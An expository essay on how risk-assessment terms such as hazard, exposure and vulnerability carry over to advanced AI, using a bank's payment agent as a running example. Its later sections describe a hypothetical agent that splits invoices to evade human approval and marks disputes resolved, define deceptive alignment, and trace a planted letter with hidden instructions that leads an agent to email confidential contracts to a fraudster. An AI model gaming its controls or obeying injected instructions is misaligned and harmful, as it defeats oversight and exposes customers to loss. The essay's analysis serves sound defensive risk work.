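# Specifying hazards and exposures in risk assessment of advanced AI

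## The vocabulary of risk assessment

Risk assessment means working out in advance what harm an activity or technology could do, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers, toxicologists, insurers and disaster planners all do it, and most start by separating the source of possible harm, called the hazard, from what it can reach. Exposure is the people and things the hazard can reach, and the extent of the contact. Vulnerability is how easily those people and things suffer damage once the hazard reaches them.

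Researchers have recently applied these terms to advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models that can write and run software, argue persuasively and operate accounts on someone's behalf, along with the products that companies build on them. The terms appeal to researchers because they let an assessor study what such a system might do wrong separately from whom it could reach. They fit AI awkwardly in places, partly because the fields they come from already used them in different ways from one another.

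### Harm, hazard and risk

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, which provides definitions for committees that write product safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. (For AI, the list also needs to include institutions, such as a banking system, since some of the harms at issue fall on them.) A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Two more terms describe what comes between a hazard and harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm.

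A bare live wire in a locked, empty building is only a hazard. Once an electrician starts work beside it, there is a hazardous situation. If the electrician's hand touches the wire, the contact is the hazardous event and the resulting burn is the harm. An insulated glove could prevent the harm without preventing the event, which is a good reason to prefer the term "hazardous event" to the previous edition's "harmful event".

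ISO/IEC defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. In this definition, exposure is therefore part of probability rather than a separate factor alongside hazard. For the electrician, exposure would be the hours spent working near the wire.

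A different standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so unexpectedly good outcomes also count as risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) does not adopt this definition for AI, because it is mainly used to manage an organisation's own affairs, while the risks of advanced AI fall on society as well as on the developer. The paper builds instead on Guide 51 and a much older paper from the engineering literature.

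*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes hazard from risk with the example of an ocean. The ocean is a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one, because the safeguards differ. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard too, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is at less risk from it.

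Their quantitative definition starts from three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events gets one answer to each question, which makes a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of scenario, probability and damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick add a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of and give it its own probability. They define a hazard as the set of pairs of scenario and damage, without the probabilities.

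Kaplan and Garrick also object to the common formula "probability times consequence", because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer "probability *and* consequence". An analyst can put the scenarios in order of damage and add up their probabilities starting from the worst. The result is a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. They define risk as this curve rather than the average damage, and because the probabilities are themselves uncertain, they ultimately represent risk as a family of curves.

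### Disaster planning, with a worked flood

The distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability comes from the study of disasters. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) maintains a terminology that the General Assembly adopted in February 2017. UNDRR's *Hazard* defines a hazard as a "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause death, injury, property damage, social and economic disruption or environmental degradation. This includes dam failures and factory explosions as well as earthquakes. UNDRR's *Hazardous event* (2017) defines a hazardous event as the manifestation of a hazard in a particular place during a particular period.

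UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) applies the term to people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets "located in hazard-prone areas". An assessor can measure exposure by counting the people or the types of assets in an area. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or assets more susceptible to a hazard's impacts.

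UNDRR characterises each hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability, whereas Guide 51, like Kaplan and Garrick, excludes likelihood from hazard and includes it only in risk. Anyone who takes a definition of "hazard" from one tradition and a risk formula from another can easily count likelihood twice or leave it out.

A small example fixes the terms. Suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of flooding a neighbourhood of 200 houses. Each house is worth $300,000, and the flood would destroy 30% of its value. The expected loss is

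0.01 × (200 × $300,000) × 0.30 = $180,000 a year.

Notes on disaster risk from the Southern African Development Community (SADC) define three components of risk, any of which a planner can act on. Hazard is the probability of an event of a certain intensity at a specific location, exposure is the stock of property in the hazard's way, and vulnerability is that property's susceptibility to damage.

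| Number | Concept | A measure that lowers it | Expected yearly loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of the flood each year | Hazard | A reservoir upstream that halves the chance | $90,000 |
| 200 houses at $300,000 each, or $60 million | Exposure | Buying and clearing 50 of the houses | $135,000 |
| 30% damage | Vulnerability | Raising the houses, so that the flood does 10% damage | $60,000 |

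Some measures could go in more than one row of such a table. A levee around houses doesn't change the river but reduces how often water reaches the houses, so one planner could list it under hazard and another under exposure. The calculated risk is the same either way, as long as nobody counts the levee in both rows.

If any factor is zero, the expected loss is zero. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on UNDRR's information site, illustrates this with two Pacific typhoons of 2013, both in the top category of strength. Lekima, in October, had winds of around 240 kilometres per hour and did not affect people or assets. Haiyan, in November, had winds of 315 kilometres per hour and affected 11 million people. The difference in wind speed hardly explains such a large difference in impact.

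Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by loss also applies to the flood. The neighbourhood's expected loss is $180,000 a year, but on average the flood costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $18 million in the other. A second neighbourhood that lost $180,000 every year to burst pipes would have the same expected loss, but could budget for it.

UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and a fourth term, capacity, which covers whatever helps people to cope. The definition does not specify the form of the function. PreventionWeb multiplies the first three factors and leaves out capacity.

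### Toxicology and insurance

Chemical regulators define hazard and exposure more narrowly. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* defines hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance, such as its capacity to burn, corrode or interfere with biological processes. Exposure is how, and in what concentration, a person or another organism comes into contact with the substance. The agency's formula is "Hazard x Exposure = Risk". Data on hazardous properties therefore apply anywhere in the world, but exposure depends on local working conditions, waste management and climate, so each country may have to estimate its own.

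The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* sets out the full procedure in four steps. Hazard identification establishes whether contact with a substance can cause a given kind of illness in people. Dose-response assessment works out how the likelihood and severity of the illness change with the amount of the substance. Exposure assessment estimates the magnitude, frequency and duration of people's contact with it. Risk characterisation combines these results by comparing the levels people encounter with the levels that cause harm.

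The arithmetic in the second step depends on whether a safe dose exists. Where toxicologists believe there is a threshold, they can divide the highest dose that produced no observed adverse effect by uncertainty factors, typically 10 for differences between test animals and humans and another 10 for differences among humans. If that dose was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the reference dose for people would be 0.5. For cancer-causing substances without a threshold, EPA draws a straight line down to zero and multiplies exposure by its slope.

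Neither calculation has a separate factor for vulnerability, so assessors have to account for the susceptibility of children or asthmatics in the dose-response step, partly through that second factor of 10. The chemical scheme also needs a dose, an amount of contact that an assessor can measure and plot against an effect, and it is far from clear what that would be for an AI system.

Insurers, by contrast, keep the parts separate on purpose. Their catastrophe models simulate thousands of possible hurricanes, floods or earthquakes to estimate what a portfolio of policies might lose. In their classic form, the models had three modules, according to *Catastrophe Modeling Insights* (Rohatgi, 2026), a review for the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. The hazard module generates events and computes the strength of each at particular places, such as the water depth at a building. The vulnerability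 module converts that strength into damage, usually with an S-shaped curve and a random element, because identical houses in the same storm can suffer different amounts of damage. The financial module applies the policies' deductibles and limits.

Exposure became a fourth module later, as insurers moved from regional estimates to estimates for single properties and began to collect detailed data on what stood where. The operational reason for keeping the modules separate, according to Assa (2026) in *NatPar*, is that a modeller can update and check each one with its own data while the outputs stay consistent. Exposure often changes fastest.

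These models replace the single 1% and 30% figures in the flood example with a range of floods, each with its own frequency and damage. They produce a loss curve much like the one Kaplan and Garrick asked for. Insurers read this curve by return period. The 100-year loss is the level that the portfolio has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year, and despite the name, losses can exceed it two years in a row.

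### The terms in AI safety

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) brought this vocabulary to AI safety researchers. The paper is mainly about existential risks, or x-risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought the literature on x-risks lacked a grounded discussion of risk, so they borrowed one from other industries.

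Hendrycks and Mazeika's definitions are close to UNDRR's. A hazard is "a source of danger with the potential to harm". Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to hazards. This definition omits UNDRR's "hazard-prone areas", which makes sense for a technology that people reach over the internet. Vulnerability is susceptibility to damage from hazards. Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish inherent hazards, which are part of the system itself, like toxic materials in a chemical plant, from systemic hazards, which arise from the people and organisations around it, for instance through poor management. A hazard with the intent to exploit a vulnerability is a threat.

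They then write the "notional equation"

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

in which "Hazard" stands for severity and prevalence and "×" merely indicates that the factors interact. This is a looser claim than the flood calculation, where the sign meant multiplication, and whether anyone could put numbers into the AI version is a separate dispute. Their illustrations come from ordinary life. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), stand far from towns (exposure) and give its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). A driver can slow down, choose a less dangerous road or wear a seatbelt.

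Hendrycks and Mazeika match the factors with four kinds of safety research:

- Robustness research, which helps AI systems to withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability.
- Monitoring research, which detects misuse or hidden functions in a model, reduces exposure.
- Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems less hazardous in themselves, for example less dishonest or less inclined to seek power, reduces the prevalence and severity of inherent hazards.
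- Systemic safety research, which deals with the surroundings in which people build and use AI, can lower all three factors.

The scheme is useful for sorting research, but the thing at risk changes from one category to the next. Under alignment, the AI system is the source of danger and may harm people. Under robustness, the AI system is itself at risk, because an attacker can exploit its vulnerability by feeding it a deceptive input. Unlike the river and the houses in the flood example, an AI system can be the hazard in one analysis and the thing exposed to a hazard in another. A claim that some measure "reduces vulnerability" therefore means little unless it specifies who or what is vulnerable.

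Hendrycks and Mazeika's last addition is "ability to cope", which divides the product of the other three terms. It closely resembles UNDRR's "capacity", since a society that can recover from an accident runs less risk from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that if people lost control of a strong AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is therefore "limitlessly great". That conclusion treats the division as actual arithmetic, although the equation's multiplication sign was only notional.

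### Model and system

AI risk assessment also has to distinguish models from systems, which the older fields did not need to do. An AI *model* is the trained network, a very large set of numbers used to turn an input into an output. An AI *system* is the model together with its tools, permissions, interface and safeguards. An *agent* is a system that uses its tools to take actions over several steps, rather than only producing text.

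Suppose a bank uses the same model in two places. On the public website, it answers questions about opening hours. In the back office, it can move money between customers' accounts. Testing the model alone would give identical results for both uses, but a mistake on the website sends one customer to a closed branch, while a mistake in the back office can empty an account before anyone notices. The difference in harm depends on what the bank has connected to the model and what checks it has placed in between.

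Touzet and colleagues complained in December 2025 that published attempts to estimate AI risk were largely limited to tests of capability. They call capabilities "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A capability score is one input to a risk calculation, and it leaves out who might misuse the model, what they would target and what steps would lead to harm. In their view, the score is at best a proxy for the hazard, though other writers on AI treat the capability itself as the hazard.

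## What counts as the hazard

People who disagree about whether an AI capability is a hazard often start from different definitions of "hazard". At least five are in use. Depending on the definition, a hazard is the character of the system, something the model can do or tends to do, a state of the larger system around it, an event, or a type of output. The choice of definition determines what an assessor counts as a hazard and who has to fix it.

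Suppose a bank's AI agent pays suppliers' invoices for the bank's business customers and makes 20,000 payments in a month. Fifty of them go to account numbers that nobody has verified, because the agent accepted new bank details from the invoices. In 40 of these cases, the supplier really had changed banks. In the other 10, a fraudster had forged the invoice. Staff recalled the money in time in 7 of those cases, and it was lost in 3.

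### Five definitions

Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, define hazards as the "concrete attributes of an AI system that might make it intrinsically dangerous". They define exposure as the context in which someone deploys the system, and vulnerability as how well prepared people are to avoid or limit the danger. They worry about a loose cluster of attributes, which they call Property X: behaving like an agent, planning far ahead and understanding how to influence outcomes. In their view, a system becomes dangerous when it combines a lot of Property X with strong capabilities.

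Matteucci and colleagues admit that nobody can yet measure Property X, so they rated some well-known systems by judgement. They gave "high" to Gato, a Google DeepMind model that could play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, and "low/medium" to ChatGPT, which could not yet act as an agent. Tesla's self-driving software got "none/low" because it plans over short periods in a narrow domain. A car can kill someone, but the definition covers only the danger that comes from a system's own pursuit of goals. They deliberately leave out systems that are dangerous because of where people deploy them. An assessor who applied this definition to the payment agent would ask how independently the agent plans, and would learn almost nothing from the 50 unverified payments.

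The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) contains commitments that developers of the most advanced models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security defines a "systemic risk source" as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors" might give rise to systemic risk, which is roughly the risk that a highly capable model does significant harm across the EU's market or society. The chapter lists 14 capabilities, such as deceiving people, attacking computers and using software tools. It also lists 10 propensities, or tendencies, such as making things up or performing unreliably.

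A further 13 sources cover the model's surroundings, including its access to tools, its number of users and the vulnerability of the environment it might affect. Older fields would have classed the last two as exposure and vulnerability. A "risk source" is therefore wider than a hazard, and an assessor who treats the two terms as synonyms and then multiplies by exposure will count the users twice. Only the capabilities and propensities correspond to a hazard. For the payment agent, these would be its skill at operating payment software and its tendency to accept new bank details without checking. An assessor can divide the problem this way even though one bank's losses would be far too small to count as systemic.

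Engineers who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for analysing complex systems such as aircraft, examine the whole system rather than only its components. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state or condition of the system that "will lead to a loss" if circumstances in the environment are at their worst. A loss is anything unacceptable to the system's stakeholders, such as a death or a leak of sensitive information.

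Leveson and Thomas add some rules that do much of the work:

- A hazard has to be something to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" is a state that could end in a crash, but if it counted as a hazard nobody would build aircraft. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" does count.
- A hazard describes the whole system. A brake failure is only a possible cause of one.
- A hazard lies within the designers' control. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material.

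For the payment agent, a hazard in this sense is "the bank sends a customer's money to an account that nobody has verified". This happened 50 times in the month, including the 40 times when no harm followed. In the worst-case environment, a fraudster empties the receiving account within minutes. Reversing the hazard statement gives the safety requirement that the bank must verify every account before sending money to it.

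The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wanted common terms for reporting what goes wrong with AI. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI hazard as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident. An incident actually leads to harm, directly or indirectly, and financial losses count as harm to property. The three payments that the bank lost are therefore incidents. The seven that staff recalled are near misses, which the paper classes as hazards. Nobody tried to steal the other 40 payments, but they also went unchecked, so whether they are hazards depends on how "plausibly" is read. One office might count 7 hazards and another 47.

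Under Guide 51, most of these would be hazardous events. The OECD's definition is broader still, because "circumstance" can cover a standing condition such as the missing check. Perset and Aranda say that elements of a system's design, training and operating context can also be hazards. They place AI-related risks under the heading of hazards as well, although a hazard is usually treated as one component of a risk.

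The fifth usage comes from testing chatbots. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sorts the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark into twelve "hazard categories", including violent crimes, hate, privacy and specialised advice. A model does badly if too many of its responses break the benchmark's rules for a category, so "hazard" here means a type of harmful output. The payment agent would produce a hazard in this sense if it explained how to launder money. The benchmark would not count any of the 50 payments as a hazard, because a payment instruction contains only an account number and an amount, and neither marks it as harmful.

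| Where the hazard lies | Hazard in the payment agent | What an assessor could count | What a probability would attach to | Who could remove the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property of the system | Planning and pursuing goals independently | Expert ratings | Whether the system has the property | The developer, by building a less agent-like model, or the bank, by choosing one |
| Capability or propensity | Skill with payment software; accepting new bank details unchecked | Test tasks completed; forged invoices accepted in tests | The harm that follows, or the behaviour on a given occasion | Mainly the developer |
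| System state | Money goes to an unverified account | 50 payments out of 20,000 | Entering the state, and then a loss once in it | The bank |
| Event | The agent pays a forged invoice and staff recall the money | 7 or 47 events | Harm following from the event | Nobody once it has happened, though the bank can prevent a repeat |
| Type of output | Advice on laundering money | Test responses that break the rules | A harmful response to a prompt of that type | The developer, through training, or the bank, with a filter |

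The system-state definition is the easiest to use in a calculation. The chance that a payment enters the hazardous state is 50 in 20,000, or 0.25%. The chance of a loss from that state is 3 in 50, or 6%. Multiplying the two gives 0.015%, or three lost payments in 20,000. Leveson and Thomas ask only whether some environment exists in which the state would lead to a loss, so they do not need either number. Their caution makes sense because the 6% could rise sharply without any change to the agent if word spread among fraudsters that it accepts new bank details.

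### Three hard cases

Suppose the model inside the payment agent could also break into other banks' computers, but nobody has ever asked it to. The Code counts this capability as a risk source because its list includes offensive cyber capabilities, whether or not anyone uses them. Like the live wire in the locked building, the capability is a hazard with nobody exposed to it. The Code also lists events that could expose people to the hazard, such as someone stealing the model or removing its safeguards.

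Leveson and Thomas's rules would not count the capability alone as a hazard, because the agent needs some of the same software skill to do its job, much as an aircraft needs to fly. An STPA analyst would instead name a state to prevent, such as "the agent runs code on a computer outside the bank". Matteucci and colleagues would register hacking skill only as part of the system's general capability, because Property X does not include it. Under the OECD's definition, the capability counts as a hazard if someone can describe a plausible route from it to an incident. A test of outputs would miss the skill if the model refused every request for help with hacking.

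The second case is a harmless model in a badly designed workflow. The agent is replaced with a simple model that reads the account number and amount from each invoice and passes them to the payment software. It cannot plan and has no dangerous skills. When a forged invoice arrives, the model correctly reads the fraudster's account number, and the money goes out because the bank never built a step for checking changed details. The model would pass tests for agency, dangerous capabilities and harmful outputs. The STPA hazard is the same as before because it never referred to the model. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from aviation, "controlled flight of aircraft into terrain", which analysts can miss if they look only for technical failures.

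The Code's long list does cover the workflow, through entries on human oversight and inappropriate use, but a developer could not discover either problem by testing the model alone. The narrower definitions therefore tend to handle one of the two cases well and the other badly. The OECD's definition can cover both, but its breadth leads to counts as far apart as 7 and 47.

The last case is goal misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that differs from what people want. Suppose the bank rewards its agent for the number of invoices it settles by their due date. A weak agent might pay some invoices twice, until staff notice and get the money back. With the same misspecified objective, a very capable agent might discover that payments under $10,000 skip human approval, then split a large disputed invoice into small ones and mark the dispute as resolved.

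*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses goal misspecification to show that AI safety researchers have been inconsistent about hazards. The paper is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. One influential framework for AI safety cases, by Clymer and colleagues, concentrates on catastrophes involving billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues consider it well established that goal misspecification is a hazard. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, whether it is a hazard only in a superintelligent system that is intentionally scheming, and who decides. They leave these questions open.

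The Guide 51 definitions, which the paper adopts, answer most of them. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so the misspecified goal is a hazard in both agents. Paying an invoice twice and splitting a disputed one are both hazardous events, whatever they cost, because the size of the damage belongs in the estimate of risk. A threshold of billions of dollars can reasonably determine which risks deserve a full safety case, but if it also defined the hazard, an unchanged flaw would become a hazard when the model improved. A list limited to catastrophic hazards would also leave out the weak agent's double payments, which are the cheapest warning the bank is likely to get.

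An STPA analyst would disagree with one part of this answer and call the misspecified goal a cause of the hazard. The hazard itself would be the bank paying money its customer does not owe, which either agent can cause. Only the Property X definition distinguishes the two agents, because only the second plans its way around the bank's controls.

### Whether capabilities are hazards

Touzet and colleagues regard capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, takes a similar view. It argues that the risks arise from the interplay between what a model can do, how malicious people behave and how vulnerable their targets are. It considers capability tests most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or how damaging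 its use would be.

This argument shows convincingly that capabilities are not *risks*, but it does not show that they are not *hazards*. We also can't tell from a chemical's toxicity who will swallow it, which is exactly why regulators call toxicity a hazard.

A better argument against equating hazards with capabilities is that a lot of harm comes from incompetence. The payment agent lost money because it failed to recognise forged invoices, and a more capable model might have recognised them. Anyone who measured the hazard by capability would then rate the safer agent as more hazardous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates risks in which a model succeeds at something people do not want from risks in which it fails at something they do want. Capability is a natural candidate for the hazard only in the first group.

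Chin nevertheless treats capabilities as hazards where possible, because they are dual-use. A model with extensive knowledge of biology can be used for medical research or to help make a weapon, so it is a *potential* source of harm. In Chin's scheme for biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin concedes that the line between hazards and other risk sources is partly subjective.

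Defenders of this usage can also argue that capability has to serve as the hazard because it is the only thing a developer can test before release. The company that trains a general-purpose model does not know whether a bank, a school or a criminal will use it, and it cannot test a workflow that nobody has built. The Code partly reflects this view. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, and may add propensities or estimates of risk. But they must also estimate the probability and severity of *harm*.

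The Code requires evaluations of capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, depending on the risk. Its examples of methods include simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. In a simulation, for example, developers could build a mock payment office and send the agent forged invoices.

Public benchmarks have mostly tested propensities. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks against the capabilities and propensities in the Code. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to make things up and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or automate AI research. The six benchmarks do not include the tests of dangerous capabilities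 that developers run themselves, so developers may still check for these capabilities. But the result suggests that what a developer can test before release depends a good deal on which tests people have built.

Ease of testing is a reason to measure capabilities, but it has no bearing on whether they are hazards. Much of the disagreement seems to come from mixing two vocabularies. "Hazard" is Guide 51's term, while "risk source" comes from ISO 31000. Chin defines the two terms separately. Jackson and colleagues write in one section that capabilities "should be viewed as risk sources", and two sections later describe the distance between harm and "hazards (latent model capabilities)". Touzet and colleagues define a hazard as "the source of risk". Given their account of capabilities, that definition would make capabilities hazards, yet they also call capabilities "merely" proxies for hazard.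 Perhaps they mean that capability scores are the proxies, which would be consistent.

Calling a capability a hazard is reasonable when the concern is misuse, provided the assessor also specifies an event and a victim. It works poorly for accidents within a particular deployment. The bank bought the payment agent for its skill with payment software, and the agent would be useless to the bank without that skill. An unverified payment is a better choice of hazard because the bank can define, count and stop it.

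### Threats, failure modes, incidents and hazard rates

A threat involves somebody who means to cause harm. In the payment example that person is the fraudster, but the 40 suppliers who had really changed banks brought about the hazardous state with no threat present. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the part of risk modelling that deals with an adversary. Chin prefers the broader term because some AI risks have no clear villain. Usage varies, however. Feakins and colleagues suggest that what AI safety researchers call a "threat model" is analogous to Guide 51's hazardous event, although a threat model usually describes a whole route to harm and a hazardous event is one step on it.

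A failure mode is a particular way a component can stop doing its job. The agent might read a 7 as a 1, or it might crash. A crash creates no hazard if staff restart the agent before any invoice falls due. The simple model that read a forged invoice perfectly was part of a hazard even though it did not fail.

Deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its trainers' aims while pursuing others, has received nearly all of these labels. Touzet and colleagues list it as a failure mode of the training method. Feakins and colleagues call it a hazardous event and, in a caption, a hazard. "Event" fits worst, because a model could be deceptively aligned for its entire lifetime without anything happening. The event would be the first harmful thing the model did as a result.

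In the OECD's scheme, an incident has already done harm. Perset and Aranda also identify serious incidents, such as those involving a death, and AI disasters, which disrupt a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a *serious* incident could have happened but did not. The seven recalled payments are therefore hazards under the OECD's scheme, but probably too minor to be near misses under the Code.

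The statistician's "hazard rate" is a different idea altogether. It is the rate at which some event happens at a given moment among those to whom it has not yet happened:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Here f(t) is the probability density of the event happening at time t, and S(t) is the probability that it has not happened by then. Suppose 1,000 banks start using payment agents on the same day and 900 lose no money in the first six months. If 9 of those 900 have their first loss in the seventh month, the hazard rate for that month is about 9/900, or 1% a month. At a constant 1% a month, a bank has roughly an 11% chance of a first loss within a year.

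The event in a hazard rate does not have to be harmful, and statisticians use the same formula for how long patients take to recover. The rate also does not show what caused a loss or how large it was. Confusion is most likely under the OECD's definition, because "the rate of hazards" then sounds like a hazard rate. The rate of hazards would count every near miss a bank had in a month, while the hazard rate, as defined here, counts only first losses and only among banks that had not yet had one.

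## How lists of AI hazards are made and what they miss

Once a bank has defined what it means by a hazard, it has to find the hazards. It can start from the features of its AI system and look for the hazards they could create, study who controls what, or use a catalogue that others have compiled. Each method finds hazards that the others tend to miss, and none can show that the list is complete.

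### Outwards from the system and back from the harm

Probabilistic risk assessment rose to prominence during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers now use it to estimate the chance of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a version for general-purpose AI, called PRA for AI. The method divides an AI system into "aspects" because a neural network has no parts comparable to the generators, lines and breakers of a power grid, whose failure rates an engineer can combine.

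The aspects fall into four groups. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning or using software tools. Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for instance in biology or computer security. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings through which the system works, including its access to tools. Impact domains are what the harm affects: individuals, society or the biosphere.

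The framework's web guide, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, divides these groups into about 60 named aspects, from "moral reasoning" to "ecological thresholds & resilience". Two finer levels cover clusters of hazards and individual hazards. The framework gives only examples at these levels and assessors have to add the entries that fit their own system, so it is closer to an index of places to look than to a list of hazards.

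One of the aspects is "autonomous data management", which includes taking in outside documents without help. Suppose the bank lets its payment agent file suppliers' letters and contracts in a searchable library that the agent consults before it acts. An assessor would apply the procedure to this aspect as follows.

1. Imagine the aspect at the highest level plausible for this system, with everything else held fixed. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. An agent that files any document from any source would also file a letter from a stranger.
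2. Look for hazards of competence, where the system succeeds at something people do not want. The agent might become so good at gathering documents that it builds files on customers' private affairs.
3. Look for hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something people do want. The agent might obey an instruction hidden in a letter as if a manager had given it.
4. Pair the aspect with others. If the agent can also send email, a planted letter becomes a way to get data out of the bank.
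5. Trace the pathway forwards, from the system to the harm.
6. Start again from the harm and trace backwards.

For the forward trace, Wisakanto and colleagues give an example of a poisoned document library that fits the bank with little change:

| Element of the pathway | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | Autonomous data management |
| Hazard next to the source | A fraudster can plant a letter containing hidden instructions |
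| Intermediate step | The agent files the letter in its library |
| Propagation | The agent retrieves the letter during a routine query and obeys it |
| Hazard next to the harm | The agent emails confidential contracts to the fraudster |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security, where the harm is a breach of confidentiality |

In the backward trace, the assessor starts with the breach and works out what must have happened just before it. One possibility leads back to the planted letter. Another is that the agent quoted one customer's contract in a message to a different customer. That pathway can occur without a fraudster and starts from poor access control, so an assessor working forwards from data management could easily miss it. The assessor then assigns each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band.

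In this scheme, the opening for a planted letter and the outgoing email are both hazards, although under Guide 51 the email would be a hazardous event. An assessor who counted hazards would therefore count this pathway twice.

Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. But breadth has limits. Sixty aspects make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, and some serious hazards need three aspects together, such as skill at reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a system. For these larger combinations, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known and imagined threats rather than going through every one, so the search then depends on what people have already listed or can imagine.

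### Following the controls

STPA, which defines a hazard as a dangerous state of the whole system, works backward from losses. In Leveson and Thomas's procedure, the bank first names the losses it cannot accept, such as a customer losing money. It then names the system-level hazards that could lead to them, such as "the bank sends a customer's money to an account that nobody has verified".

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. At the bank, managers set rules for the staff and the agent. The agent instructs the payment software, and staff can put a payment on hold. The software reports completed payments to the agent, which writes a daily summary for the staff.

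Each order in the diagram is a control action, and the analyst checks four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the order "hold this payment", they might look like this:

| How the control action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order when it is needed | Staff let a payment to a changed account go through, because the daily summary lists only completed payments |
| Somebody gives the order when it does harm | Staff hold a hospital's payment to a verified supplier, and the supplier stops deliveries |
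| The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence | Staff hold the payment after the money has left |
| The order ends too soon or lasts too long | The hold lapses after 24 hours, before anyone has telephoned the supplier |

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. For example, the staff may believe that the agent checks changed bank details, while the agent's developer assumed that the staff do. This can happen even if everyone does their job as they understand it and the model is excellent. The misunderstanding could cost the bank's customers a lot of money, but it has no obvious place in a list of dangerous capabilities.

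*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions, selected some of them and worked out how they could occur. This identified causal factors that an unstructured analysis may miss. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one analyst studying one hypothetical deployment. A stronger test would give the same system to several teams, some using STPA and some using a plain list, and compare what they found.

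Chin recommends STPA for risks with non-linear causes, such as feedback loops or small failures that interact, and traditional techniques for risks with linear causes. But STPA can find only what is in the diagram. If the bank's analyst leaves out the company that supplies the model and can update it overnight, the analysis will miss unsafe updates. The supplier has no single control structure to draw because it sells to thousands of customers.

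### Looking hazards up

Consulting a catalogue is much quicker. The best known for AI is the MIT AI Risk Repository. For its first version, Slattery and colleagues (2024) extracted 777 risks from 43 existing classifications. They sorted the risks by cause (whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment) and by subject (7 domains, divided into 23 subdomains). The existing classifications covered only about a third of the subdomains on average, and none covered all of them.

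That result is a good argument for pooling lists, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend the repository as a source of ideas for their own finer levels. But a repository built this way can contain only what somebody has already published. It also contains fewer than 777 separate dangers, because different authors describe the same danger in different words.

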